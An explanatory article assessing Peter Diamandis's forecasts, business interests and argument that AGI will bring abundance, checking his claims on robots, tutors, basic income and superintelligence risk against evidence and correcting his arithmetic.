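# Peter Diamandis on AGI, abundance and risk

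## Who is Peter Diamandis, and how have his earlier predictions fared?

Peter Diamandis (born 1961) is an American entrepreneur, author and conference host who has argued since 2012 that fast-improving technology will meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth. He earned degrees in molecular genetics and aerospace engineering at MIT and a medical degree at Harvard, but practices neither medicine nor engineering. In 1994 he founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which offers large cash prizes to teams that solve a stated technical problem. He took the idea from Charles Lindbergh's account of flying to Paris, a feat for which aviators had spent a combined $400,000 trying to win a $25,000 prize. He told Tad Friend that this leverage amazed him, according to Friend's New Yorker profile, *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). In 1996 he announced a $10 million prize for private crewed spaceflight,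 before anyone had put up the money. A team backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won it in 2004.

His interests shifted in 2005, when he read *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts that human and machine intelligence will merge by 2045. In 2008 the two men founded Singularity University, which is unaccredited and sells executives short courses on emerging technology. Diamandis grew frustrated with it and in 2013 started Abundance360, a forum so similar that Singularity more or less had to buy it. Its organisers describe it as a year-round programme for entrepreneurs, investors and executives. Its main event is an annual summit, for which people paid up to $50,000 in 2025. Diamandis also writes a newsletter, Metatrends, and hosts the Moonshots podcast, whose "WTF Just Happened in Tech" panels discuss the latest AI news.

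Much of his income depends on other people sharing his expectations. He charges $250,000 for a speech abroad and $70,000 for one near his home in Santa Monica. Fountain Life, a chain of longevity clinics he co-founded, charges $21,500 a year for membership. His venture firm, Bold Capital, has $600 million invested, about sixty per cent of it in companies that aim to lengthen healthy life. It also owns part of Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He runs a separate AI fund with Dave Blundin, a regular on the podcast panels. The partners of his September 2026 event, Moonshots LIVE, include Google and Salesforce, and its backers include the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz.

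Diamandis told Friend, "I'm a walking conflict of interest, but I announce them!" Jamie Justice, who runs XPRIZE's competition for treatments that reverse the effects of ageing, said the foundation had to legally remove Diamandis from any part in the judging because the entrants include a company in his fund's portfolio and another that his best friend runs. Diamandis has donated five years of his $250,000 salary as chairman to the prize. In an interview with the website Lifespan.io, *Peter Diamandis*, he responded to the charge that his longevity businesses serve only the rich. He said that his $70,000 trips to laboratories connect wealthy investors with the field, and that he gives away what he learns there in podcasts, books and blogs.

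Diamandis can profit from a forecast and still be right, but his interests do affect which evidence he passes on, and Friend found that he judged it generously. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speculated that AI might double the human lifespan in five to ten years, Diamandis began repeating the remark as confirmation, although Amodei had hedged it and is not an expert in medicine. Diamandis also praised a blood filter from the company ExThera to an audience of doctors. The New York Times then reported that at least six cancer patients had died after treatment at an Antigua clinic that used the filter. ExThera maintains that the patients knew the treatment was experimental. Diamandis said the report had "paused a lot" of his clinic's plans with the company, which he said had also had some incredible breakthroughs.

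### The terms he uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, rather than only at a single task such as chess or translation. Researchers define AGI differently, so two people who predict the same date for it may be expecting different machines. Superintelligence, which Diamandis calls "digital superintelligence", is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit human interests.

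Most of the other terms are Diamandis's own. He uses "abundance" to mean a world in which everyone has enough food, water, energy, healthcare and education, not one in which everyone lives in luxury. He expects exponential technology to bring this about. In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) define exponential technology as any technology that regularly doubles in performance while its price drops. Their standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip keeps doubling at little or no extra cost. They argue that once engineers can turn another product into computer code, it starts to improve as fast as chips do.

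How fast that is depends on the doubling time, which the authors state carelessly. They give Moore's law as a doubling every eighteen months in one passage and every year in another. Over ten years, the first rate yields about a hundredfold improvement and the second about a thousandfold.

Diamandis and Kotler use "convergence" to mean several exponential technologies combining so that each speeds up the others. Their example is PRIMA, a two-millimetre-wide implant that restores some sight to people with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Glasses with a camera project infrared light onto the chip, which turns the light into signals for the surviving nerve cells. The implant became possible only when computing, AI, very small electronics and new materials were all good enough. The example is fair, but they overstate the trial's results. They write that all thirty-two people improved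 by twenty-three letters on the eye chart. In the results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in October 2025, twenty-six of the thirty-two had a clinically meaningful gain, which is still remarkable for people who were legally blind.

### The six Ds

Diamandis argues that an exponential technology passes through six stages: digitized, deceptive, disruptive, demonetized, dematerialized and democratized. His most frequent example is photography, which was digitized in 1975 when Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a camera that stored a picture as 10,000 numbers on a cassette tape.

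In the deceptive stage, repeated doubling still produces numbers too small to attract notice. Sasson's camera had 0.01 megapixels (a megapixel is a million points of light). Five doublings bring that to 0.32, which a manager at a film company would still see as close to zero. Two more give 1.28 megapixels, and the tenth gives 10.24. After *n* doublings the camera has 0.01 × 2ⁿ megapixels, so each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined. Thirty doublings multiply the starting figure by about a billion, while thirty additions of 0.01 would multiply it by thirty-one. People who expect the next decade to resemble the last one are assuming steady additions when they should be assuming doublings.

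Disruption comes when the new product is good enough to take the old one's customers. Demonetization means that a product's price falls towards zero once software can supply it. With no film to buy or develop, one more photograph costs nothing. The camera then dematerializes as it becomes part of the phone, and photography is democratized because billions of people own phones. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. "Beware the Kodak moment" became Diamandis's warning to executives. He used it in the World Economic Forum video *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world* (2015), where he said that they had not seen one per cent of the change that the next ten years would bring.

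This is a neat history of photography, but as a forecasting method it omits the two things a forecaster most needs, which are how long each doubling takes and when the doubling stops. Suppose that pixel counts double every eighteen months. Sasson's 0.01 megapixels then become 1.28 in about 1986, and Kodak did build a 1.4-megapixel sensor that year. Anyone who trusted the curve in 1986 would have been right about the fate of film, but would have expected cameras with more than 10,000 megapixels by 2005, over a thousand times the five to eight megapixels of those then in the shops. Buyers had little use for more, and manufacturers used their gains to make cameras cheaper and smaller instead.

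### Four books

Diamandis has set out the case in four books with the journalist Steven Kotler. In *Abundance* (2012), they argued that exponential technologies, small inventors, rich philanthropists and billions of people newly online could together meet every person's basic needs within about twenty-five years. The book reached number two on the New York Times bestseller list. *Bold* (2015) is a manual for entrepreneurs that presents the six Ds in full, alongside advice on crowdsourcing and setting very large goals. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) is about convergence, which they expected to accelerate already rapid change. *We Are as Gods* (April 2026) treats abundance as having begun to arrive. It presents the remaining difficulty as psychological, because human brains evolved for scarcity and cannot take in what is happening, so most of its advice is about training the mind.

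The Kirkus reviewer called Diamandis's latest book, *We Are as Gods*, provocative and bracing, but found the question of who will control these technologies "conspicuously absent". The reviewer also thought Diamandis and his co-author, Kotler, were too sanguine about the collection of personal data. The book partly answers these criticisms with a chapter and an appendix of charts on "the dark side of abundance". Its opening chapter, however, supports the reviewer's point about control. It sorts modern technology under ten kinds of Old Testament miracle, and includes facial recognition, predictive policing, sentencing algorithms and autonomous weapons among the wonders without discussing who uses them against whom.

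Diamandis expressed the same view in a June 2026 newsletter. He wrote that satellites, cars and billions of connected devices will soon be watching everyone, and that people behave better when someone is watching. Novak (2026) reported on the newsletter with some alarm in *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us 'Behave Better'*.

### How the predictions have fared

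In August 2026, in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, Diamandis (2026) asked his followers how technology companies could win back the public. His favorite answer was that they should "prove out the abundance thesis" with results people can see in their daily lives. His own forecasts can reasonably be held to the same test. He claims a clear success in transport. Diamandis and Kotler say that in 2012 they predicted autonomous cars, flying cars, warehouse robots and delivery drones, which would move people and goods more safely, cleanly and cheaply than ever before. "Today, our prediction is reality," they write.

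For autonomous cars this is about half true. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has sold driverless rides to the public since 2020. By the end of 2025, shortly before the book came out, it was selling hundreds of thousands a week in five American metropolitan areas, and Baidu ran a comparable service in Chinese cities. Waymo's own crash records show far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause on the same streets, so "safer" looks right where the cars run. But the rides were not cheaper. In San Francisco in spring 2025, the price-comparison firm Obi found that an average Waymo ride cost about $20, against roughly $15 for an Uber. Driverless rides were not yet abundant either, compared with the more than thirty million trips a day that Uber's drivers completed worldwide. The book's own evidence is that over thirty autonomous car companies exist, which measures investment rather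 than the safety, price or availability of rides.

Drone delivery has the best record of the four, though most households have never received a parcel by drone. Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016 and passed a million deliveries in 2024. Diamandis can claim some credit for the field because a group at Singularity University started Matternet, one of the first drone-delivery companies, in 2011.

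The claim does not hold for flying taxis. Diamandis and Kotler write that flying car companies "are operational in the Middle East and Asia". In March 2025 the Chinese regulator allowed two operators of EHang's pilotless two-seater to sell passenger flights, beginning with sightseeing. At the end of that year the American company Joby was running test flights in Dubai and had not yet carried a paying passenger. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* opens at a conference where Uber's managers promised a working air-taxi service in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023. Uber sold that business to Joby in December 2020, eleven months after the book appeared.

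Hyperloop travel never became available. Diamandis sat on the board of Hyperloop One, which planned to send passenger pods through near-vacuum tubes at airline speeds. Its managers aimed to have lines working by 2021. In November 2020, two employees rode 500 metres along a test track in Nevada at 172 kilometres an hour. The company closed in December 2023.

Asteroid mining is the clearest test of Diamandis's predictions, because he co-founded and co-chaired the company that attempted it, and the company gave dates. Before the launch of Planetary Resources, its founders said it would add trillions of dollars to the world's output. IEEE Spectrum's *Billionaires Seeking Otherworldly Riches* observed that it was unclear how the company would choose its asteroids and "even less clear" how it would make money. The press release the next day gave a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year. According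 to Engadget's *Planetary Resources reveals plan for prospecting asteroids, creating interstellar gas stations* (2012), the company would launch its first space telescope within eighteen to twenty-four months and survey its first asteroids by the end of the decade. Swarms of twenty-kilogram craft would do the work at a hundredth of the usual cost. The founders relied on unnamed future technologies for the mining itself.

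Planetary Resources put two small test satellites into orbit, in 2015 and 2018, but neither went near an asteroid. The company ran short of money, and the blockchain firm ConsenSys took over what was left of it in October 2018. American and Japanese government probes reached asteroids that year and later brought samples back to Earth.

Diamandis has predicted trends better than products, at least in direction. In a 2015 essay, he predicted that by 2025 there would be 100 billion connected devices and all eight billion people would be online. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the number of people online in 2025 at about six billion, roughly twice as many as when he wrote. His device forecast was much less accurate. Novak reports that his latest figure is 40 billion by 2030, less than half the earlier number and five years later. His best prediction was about solar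 power, which was central to *Abundance*. Panel prices fell by about ninety per cent between 2010 and 2020.

Progress on global poverty is harder to judge. The World Bank estimates that the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day (at 2017 prices) fell from 38 per cent in 1990 to about 8.5 per cent in 2024. But most of the fall came before 2015, when few of the technologies in *Abundance* had reached poor countries, and much of it happened in China, through farm reform, factories and trade. Diamandis and Kotler also say that access to food has measurably improved since 2012, but UN agencies estimate that 8.2 per cent of people went hungry in 2024, a larger share than before the pandemic. Diamandis and Kotler gave themselves until the late 2030s, so the main prediction of *Abundance* is still open, though it is behind schedule on poverty and hunger.

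Diamandis's predictions have generally fared better for mass-produced technologies such as chips, solar panels and telephones, which get cheaper at a fairly predictable rate as factories make more of them. His misses include air taxis, which need regulatory approval, hyperloops, which need routes and several billion dollars, and asteroid mines, which need customers. These requirements don't become twice as easy to meet every eighteen months. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, raised a related objection about biology, telling Friend that the tools improve exponentially but the problems "also get exponentially harder as you go deeper". Diamandis has set a test for his predictions in this area, telling Friend that he will consider it a failure if everyone has not gained twenty to thirty more healthy years by about 2050.

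### Singularity University and the January 2021 summit

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of Singularity University, one of the institutions Diamandis built to spread these ideas. It reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, that an executive had aided a theft, and that the organisation had discriminated against staff. It also reported that Google had stopped giving money. The chief executive, Rob Nail, replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018) that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found Singularity's employment practices compliant. He wrote that Google had reduced its support for one programme because Singularity was redesigning it, and that Google still backed another.

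Nail answered the point about Google in detail but the allegations of misconduct only in general terms. His appeal to a predecessor is also weaker than it sounds. A November 2019 Bloomberg report, quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, suggests that he had run Singularity since about 2011, before the present for-profit company took over the name. The report also announced his departure and job cuts, and described a long decline.

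Covid-19 broke out at Abundance360, an event Diamandis held indoors in Culver City in January 2021. Eileen Guo investigated the outbreak for MIT Technology Review, and her article appears with annotations in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021). Diamandis brought together at least 84 people, about thirty of them members who paid $30,000 a year, while intensive-care units in Southern California were full and a state order forbade private gatherings of any size. Two months earlier, Singularity's head of content had warned him in writing that the event looked like "a PR crisis waiting to happen". Diamandis relied on testing people within 72 hours before arrival, on arrival and every morning after that. He did not enforce masks or ask anyone to quarantine first. The virus can incubate for several days before a test detects it, and the first positive result came two days after the in-person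 meetings ended. Guo counted at least twenty cases by mid-February, including family members. A month later the figure was at least 32, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward*.

"I was wrong," Diamandis wrote in a blog post on 12 February, which the news agency AP (2021) reported. He said negative tests had given him a false sense of security, and he now accepted that masks and distancing work. The apology was plain, but it came two days after health officials had visited the venue and just before an interview with Guo. He also defended the event, arguing that it had been a studio broadcast with a small live audience, not a conference. He had not applied for a filming permit, and Culver City was not issuing any for indoor work. He admitted to Guo that nobody had reported the cases to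 the health department, although California law required it, and explained that he and half his staff had been ill in bed. While the outbreak was spreading, he had asked employees to keep all Covid-related communication on a single private channel.

In a March follow-up, Guo reported that Abundance360 had also invited attendees to a private webinar, where a physician recommended fraudulent treatments for the infection. According to The Open Notebook, the treatments included colloidal silver and amniotic fluid, and the seller was a company that Diamandis had co-founded and where he was a director.

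## Why does he expect AGI to bring abundance, and for whom?

In 2012 Diamandis expected abundance to come from many technologies improving at the same time. He now expects AI to drive progress in all the others, because every hard problem needs expert attention and AGI would make that attention cheap. His argument has six steps.

1. AGI arrives by about 2029, and superintelligence follows.
2. Thinking comes to cost little more than electricity, so researchers can apply huge amounts of it to any problem. In *Solve Everything*, which Diamandis wrote with the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, mathematics, code and physics yield first, in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials and biology follow by 2031, according to Wissner-Gross's newsletter, The Innermost Loop.
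3. Humanoid robots make physical work cheap too.
4. Cheap research and cheap labour bring cheap energy and materials. Cheap energy then brings fresh water, because removing salt from seawater takes a lot of it.
5. Wages and expertise are the main cost of most goods, so prices fall towards zero. Houses and surgery go the way of photographs.
6. Rich people pay for the first, unreliable versions of each product. The price then drops, and everyone gains access.

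Diamandis expects all this by 2035. In Metatrends' *Solving Everything* he promises that by then every person will have a team of AI agents and every child a tutor in any language. The forecast for mathematics has held up well. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. But while the first two steps concern software, the last four also need factories, land and other people's consent, as did most of the products he wrongly predicted in the past.

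### The 2029 date

Diamandis takes his date for AGI from Kurzweil, who said in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, he calls Kurzweil his mentor and credits him with 86 per cent accuracy. That figure comes from a 2010 report in which Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) points out that some independent estimates are much lower.

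Kurzweil's date has held up better than the evidence for it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast later that month, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Kurzweil's forecast is now towards the early middle of the range. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, Diamandis (2026) reports that even the historian Yuval Noah Harari finds it "so conservative".

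Diamandis has not kept to one meaning of AGI, however. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Tom Bilyeu, he said that it had already arrived, according to Summify's *AGI Is Here*, a machine-written summary. If it has, AGI can exist while most prices have not fallen at all, and we can infer little about when abundance will come from when AGI arrives. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, the six years from 2029 to 2035 is very little time to rebuild energy, farming and housing.

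### What thirty doublings amount to

In 2023 Diamandis debated the geopolitical strategist Peter Zeihan on the programme Open to Debate. When the moderator suggested that AI increases inequality, he replied that any digitized technology looks unimpressive at first but is "a billion-fold bigger" thirty doublings later, according to Podchaser's transcript. He also applied this calculation to digital cameras in an interview with Singularity University, but the resolution of even the sharpest phone cameras is only about fourteen doublings above that of the first digital camera, built by Steven Sasson.

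It is also unclear what doubles in AI. Chip makers can count calculations per second or per dollar, but intelligence has no such unit. The closest thing to a conversion from computing to intelligence comes from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who measured how well language models predict text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that prediction error shrinks in proportion to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is the computing used in training. Doubling *C* therefore multiplies the error by about 0.97. Thirty doublings, or about a billion times the computing, multiply it by about 0.35, which removes roughly two thirds of the error.

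Small reductions in error have still brought large new abilities, and better algorithms have added to what the chips can do. But nobody can infer a billionfold gain in intelligence from a billionfold gain in computing. Kurzweil has given very different figures for 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase in intelligence, or about thirty doublings, while in a Moonshots conversation excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation he says a thousandfold, or about ten.

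A more useful yardstick is the length of the tasks an AI can finish, measured in human working time. In *Solving Everything*, Diamandis cites a chart that shows AI completing fifteen-minute tasks reliably today, two-day projects by 2030 and two-year projects by 2035. He then follows the curve to 2050, when AI should manage the equivalent of 113 million years of continuous work. That would take almost twenty-six more doublings after 2035, and he gives no reason to think the curve will last that long.

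### Cheaper answers, longer lives and a tutor for every child

Diamandis is right that AI is rapidly getting cheaper. In Into the Impossible's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* (2026), he told Keating, a physicist, that the cost of running models had fallen by 99 per cent in a year. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92 per cent. The cost has fallen faster for some tasks. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about thirty cents a question in January 2025, but only 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. That is a fall of nearly 99 per cent a year, so Diamandis's figure fits a fast case better than the typical one. Yusof (2026), in *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the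 future of humanity*, quotes his understandable surprise that billions of people can use such models for free.

Medicine moves more slowly. According to Summify, Diamandis told Bilyeu that we might reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2033, a date he takes from Kurzweil. At that point, research would add more than a year of life for every year that passes. He has also backed the idea with an XPRIZE, which Friend reports will pay up to $81 million for a treatment that, by 2030, makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger. The geneticist David Sinclair credits the prize with turning researchers' attention from mice to people, though many of the clinicians Friend spoke to doubted that anyone could meet the target.

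Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better guide to the pace. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the compound in about eighteen months, but its human trials will have lasted about eight years. In September 2026 the company announced, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that it had begun a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before regulators decide. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross hope that a "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to stand in for biology, will speed this up. It could spare companies many failed candidates. But researchers would have to check its predictions against results in patients before regulators could accept them in place of human trials, and for treatments that slow ageing, researchers would have to wait for people to age to do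 so.

The evidence on AI tutors is mixed. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reported a trial of Google's own Gemini tutor. After teachers led eight weeks of lessons with it, maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there, and stronger students gained most. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's AI tutor in eighteen Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues followed thirty instructors at an American university and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with a tutor than in other sections of the same course.

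The trials differ in age group, subject and software, so they don't support a single conclusion about AI tutoring. Diamandis promises access, but lack of access was not the problem in Tennessee. The best result came where a teacher ran the sessions, and the cost of a teacher's time does not fall 13-fold a year.

### Robots and smaller companies

Steps three to five depend on robots. Diamandis told Bilyeu that a humanoid robot would cost about $20,000 to buy or $300 a month to lease. The think tank RethinkX calculates a robot's hourly cost by dividing its lifetime cost by the hours it works. A robot that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and works 20,000 hours, or about ten years of a full-time job, costs $10 an hour. By the same method, a $20,000 robot would cost $1 an hour, plus electricity and repairs if these are extra.

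The sum works only if an hour of the robot's work replaces an hour of a person's. Koetsier reports in *Humanoid robots in homes by 2026* that Diamandis predicted humanoid robots would be helping in homes "by 2026 in beta". His prediction was close. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but it planned for human operators to guide the machine remotely through chores it had not learned. Those chores would still take a person's time, so the robot does not yet make labour free.

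Diamandis expects companies to shrink even if robots arrive later than he predicts. In *Exponential Organizations 2.0* (2023), a management handbook he wrote with Salim Ismail and Michael Malone, he advises them to keep few permanent staff, hire on demand, rent their equipment and leave routine decisions to algorithms. He told Bilyeu that companies might cut their workforce to a fifth of its present size. He also expects the same tools to let one person start a business that once needed lawyers, engineers and a marketing department. He cited data showing the number of one-person businesses had doubled in a quarter.

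These two trends do not obviously balance. In the 2023 debate he said that start-ups that used to need 50 to 200 people now need two or three. If a company of a hundred people dismisses eighty, those eighty would have to found about thirty such firms to replace their jobs, and find customers for all of them. A count of new businesses also does not show how many provide their owners with a living.

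Diamandis is more worried about AI's effect on young workers than his reputation suggests. Diamandis (2026), in *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People*, contrasts a 22-year-old biology graduate who had applied for 511 jobs with a 27-year-old engineer at Cisco. The graduate was turned down for a job at Whole Foods after a chatbot interviewed her. Cisco's president gave the engineer unlimited use of AI, a team of two and 24 months to rewrite 98 per cent of the company's old code. Diamandis writes that employers are automating "the bottom rungs of the career ladder" before anyone knows how the next generation will climb it. He also accepts that AI is not to blame for every weakness in the job market.

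Diamandis hopes that his own teenage sons will become entrepreneurs. But the engineer he uses as an example of success was well placed before anyone gave him unlimited AI, having already co-founded a translation start-up, which Cisco bought. Diamandis also acknowledges that the rewrite has yet to succeed. In comparing the two, he doesn't suggest how the biology graduate could have reached the engineer's position.

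### From a basic income to a high one

If most people cannot earn enough from work, they need another income. Elon Musk proposes a universal high income, which he has also called a universal "you can have whatever you want" income (Fortune, 2026). In the spring 2026 Metatrends essay *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)*, Diamandis tries to explain how a country would get there. He presents it as a thought experiment.

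In the first phase Diamandis describes, up to 2028, AI displaces workers and the American government pays people $3,000 a month. From 2028 companies fund more of these payments through an "automation dividend", paying into a national fund according to how many workers their AI and robots replace. From 2031 to 2035 the cost of transport, housing, healthcare, food and energy collapses, so the same $3,000 a month buys a middle-class life.

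The mechanism makes sense, but several of the sums do not. Diamandis would pay only the 50 to 80 million people who need the money most, so the income would not be universal. He puts the cost at $2 to $3 trillion a year and subtracts $400 to $600 billion in administrative savings from merging existing programmes. He says this leaves $1 to $1.5 trillion, but the correct range is $1.4 to $2.6 trillion. The savings are also doubtful, since Social Security, the largest programme he lists, spends only about 0.5 per cent of its budget on administration.

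His housing figures are less accurate. He writes that labour makes up 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of building a home and that robots will cut labour costs by 50 to 70 per cent, reducing the price of a $350,000 home to $110,000. But those percentages would reduce the price by only 20 to 35 per cent, to between $227,500 and $280,000. Even if labour cost nothing, the home would cost at least $175,000. For transport, he expects a driverless mile to cost 20 to 40 cents but uses only the lower figure to calculate a household's bill. He also assumes 13,500 miles a year, which is roughly what one American driver covers, though many households have two drivers.

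None of this includes land, which robots cannot make. Diamandis replies that people pay for central land because they need to be near jobs, shops and doctors, and that remote work, satellite internet and AI healthcare would remove that need and let them live elsewhere in the country. This is a good answer for someone who lives in San Francisco only because of an office there, but a weaker one for anyone who wants to live near family or by the sea. Pueyo, in *AI*, asks what would stop people wanting fifty beach houses once most goods cost next to nothing, and proposes an equal income to share out what remains scarce. Cheaper food and transport would also leave people more money to bid for the same houses, which could push up prices in good locations.

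Diamandis himself raises the harder problem of timing. He writes that between about 2026 and 2031, a period he calls "the valley", people will have lost their wages while most things are still expensive. He expects political anger to peak then. He passes on a similar warning from Andrew Yang, who campaigned for president on a basic income. In Basic Income Earth Network's *Peter Diamandis promotes Andrew Yang, UBI, and Scott Santens*, Yang predicts a "brutal" one to three years in which people need a basic income, then three to eight years of building universal basic services, before any high income arrives.

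Diamandis wants to bridge the valley with the monthly payments, a 32-hour week at full pay and an Abundance XPRIZE. The prize would reward a team for supplying a family of four with housing, food, water, electricity, internet access and transport for $1,000 a month. He hopes to reach that price between 2027 and 2029, but in the spring XPRIZE was still looking for someone to fund the competition. He opposes slowing automation to protect jobs because he expects the robots that replace workers to lower prices too. The trade-off is real, but workers would have to accept a definite loss now for a gain that depends on housing getting much cheaper, and his own percentages do not produce the fall in prices he promises.

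### Who gets the gains

The moderator of the 2023 debate asked both men for whom the future would be abundant. Diamandis said a person's country and income matter "in the beginning" but not at the end. He gave the example of mobile phones, which were once for Wall Street traders, whereas billions of people now own a $40 handset. He called this a "non-stoppable" force and said AI would give the poorest child and the wealthiest the same teacher and doctor.

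Zeihan expected North America to do well and ageing, import-dependent economies to do badly, with China ceasing to exist as a unified industrial economy within ten years. He also argued that the conditions for rapid innovation had already ended, because retiring baby boomers were withdrawing their savings and the best AI chips depended on some 9,000 companies, many with no competitor. Diamandis replied that AI would help engineers rebuild supply chains much faster. Diamandis has been closer to right about innovation so far, since investment in AI and the abilities of the models have grown enormously. Zeihan's point about fragile supply chains still stands, because nobody has had to rebuild one of that size quickly.

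By 2026 Diamandis no longer described the spread of benefits as unstoppable. In *From UBI to UHI* he warns that lower production costs "do not automatically translate into lower consumer prices". His example is mobile data, which he says has become more expensive over the past decade while networks became cheaper to run, with the gains going to shareholders. He wants governments to enforce competition, buy basic services in bulk and perhaps subsidise them. This is a large concession, because it means step six of his argument does not follow from step five without political decisions. It also partly answers the Kirkus reviewer's complaint that *We Are as Gods* leaves out who will control the technology. Nikola Danaylov pressed Diamandis's co-author, Steven Kotler, on the same weakness, asking whether the rich philanthropists *Abundance* had counted on were visionaries or new robber barons.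 In *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, Danaylov (2026) reports Kotler's view that technology will save nobody without large-scale cooperation.

In November Diamandis turned from prices to ownership. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) still predicts that Washington will end up paying everybody $3,000 a month, but he now calls this "the renter's path", because people who live on a cheque own nothing that grows in value. He would rather give them shares. He welcomes Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child and Anthropic's plan to put five per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund, both announced in October. He acknowledges that together they come to only about $85 billion, or what Americans earn in two days.

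Small holdings compound into small sums, which limits Diamandis's argument that "A paycheck gets spent. Shares compound." One SpaceX share, worth $146 when Musk made his promise, would be worth about $490 after eighteen years of growth at seven per cent a year. Diamandis calculates that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion annually. A fund would need about $67 trillion to cover that by paying out four per cent of its value each year. That is roughly 700 to 900 times the value of Anthropic's five per cent.

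As precedents for sharing ownership, Diamandis cites the Homestead Act of 1862, under which settlers claimed 270 million acres, and Alaska's oil fund. In both cases a government gave away something it controlled: land, much of it taken from Native Americans, and royalties from state-owned oil fields. Private companies own most of the computing power that he calls this century's equivalent, so someone would have to persuade, pay or compel them to share it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would force the major AI companies to give up a one-time 50 per cent stake. He estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and at first pay each American a little over $1,000 a year. Diamandis puts the cost of a stable life in an average part of the country at $36,000.

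## Why does he think the benefits outweigh the risks?

Diamandis accepts that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but he thinks humanity would be in more danger without it. At the March 2024 Abundance Summit, he argued that a benevolent superintelligence would greatly raise humanity's chances of surviving. He recalled on Moonshots (2025) that questions raised at the summit included whether the human race can survive a digital superintelligence and whether it can survive without one.

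Speaking to Diamandis at the summit, Elon Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but thought the likely good outcome outweighed the risk. Diamandis released the conversation as Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink* (2024). Musk gave the same range that October while raising billions for his own AI company, xAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*.

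Diamandis thinks an estimate like Musk's is only half of a comparison, because a world without superintelligence has dangers of its own. That is a fair point. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the middle of Musk's range, and that if it turns out well, it removes every other threat to humanity's survival. If those other threats add up to 7 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving is 93 per cent without superintelligence and 85 per cent with it. The 7 per cent is roughly the difference between two of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten.

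More generally, let *p* be the probability that the superintelligence is benevolent and *q* the risk from everything else. The chance of survival is *p* with superintelligence and 1 − *q* without it, so building it helps only if *p* is greater than 1 − *q*. In this example, Diamandis would have to be more than 93 per cent sure that the superintelligence would be benevolent. He specifies a "benevolent" superintelligence, which sets *p* at 100 per cent and makes his claim true almost by definition.

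Diamandis could defend the claim by rating the other risks higher. If they totalled 40 per cent, superintelligence would raise the chance of survival from 60 to 85 per cent. His co-author, Steven Kotler, may be that pessimistic. Kotler said on the 2025 podcast that people must learn to cooperate at scale or "we're going to die probably in the next 20 years". He also recalled that, while writing *Abundance*, he and Diamandis had privately wondered whether the real choice was "abundance or bust".

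The near-term danger Diamandis stresses most is people using AI to do harm, for instance by designing a new virus. Developers create that danger on the way to superintelligence, so it is a reason to build superintelligence only if someone will develop dangerous AI anyway. Diamandis believes someone will, and he told Kotler that AI has no off switch.

### Building it now or later

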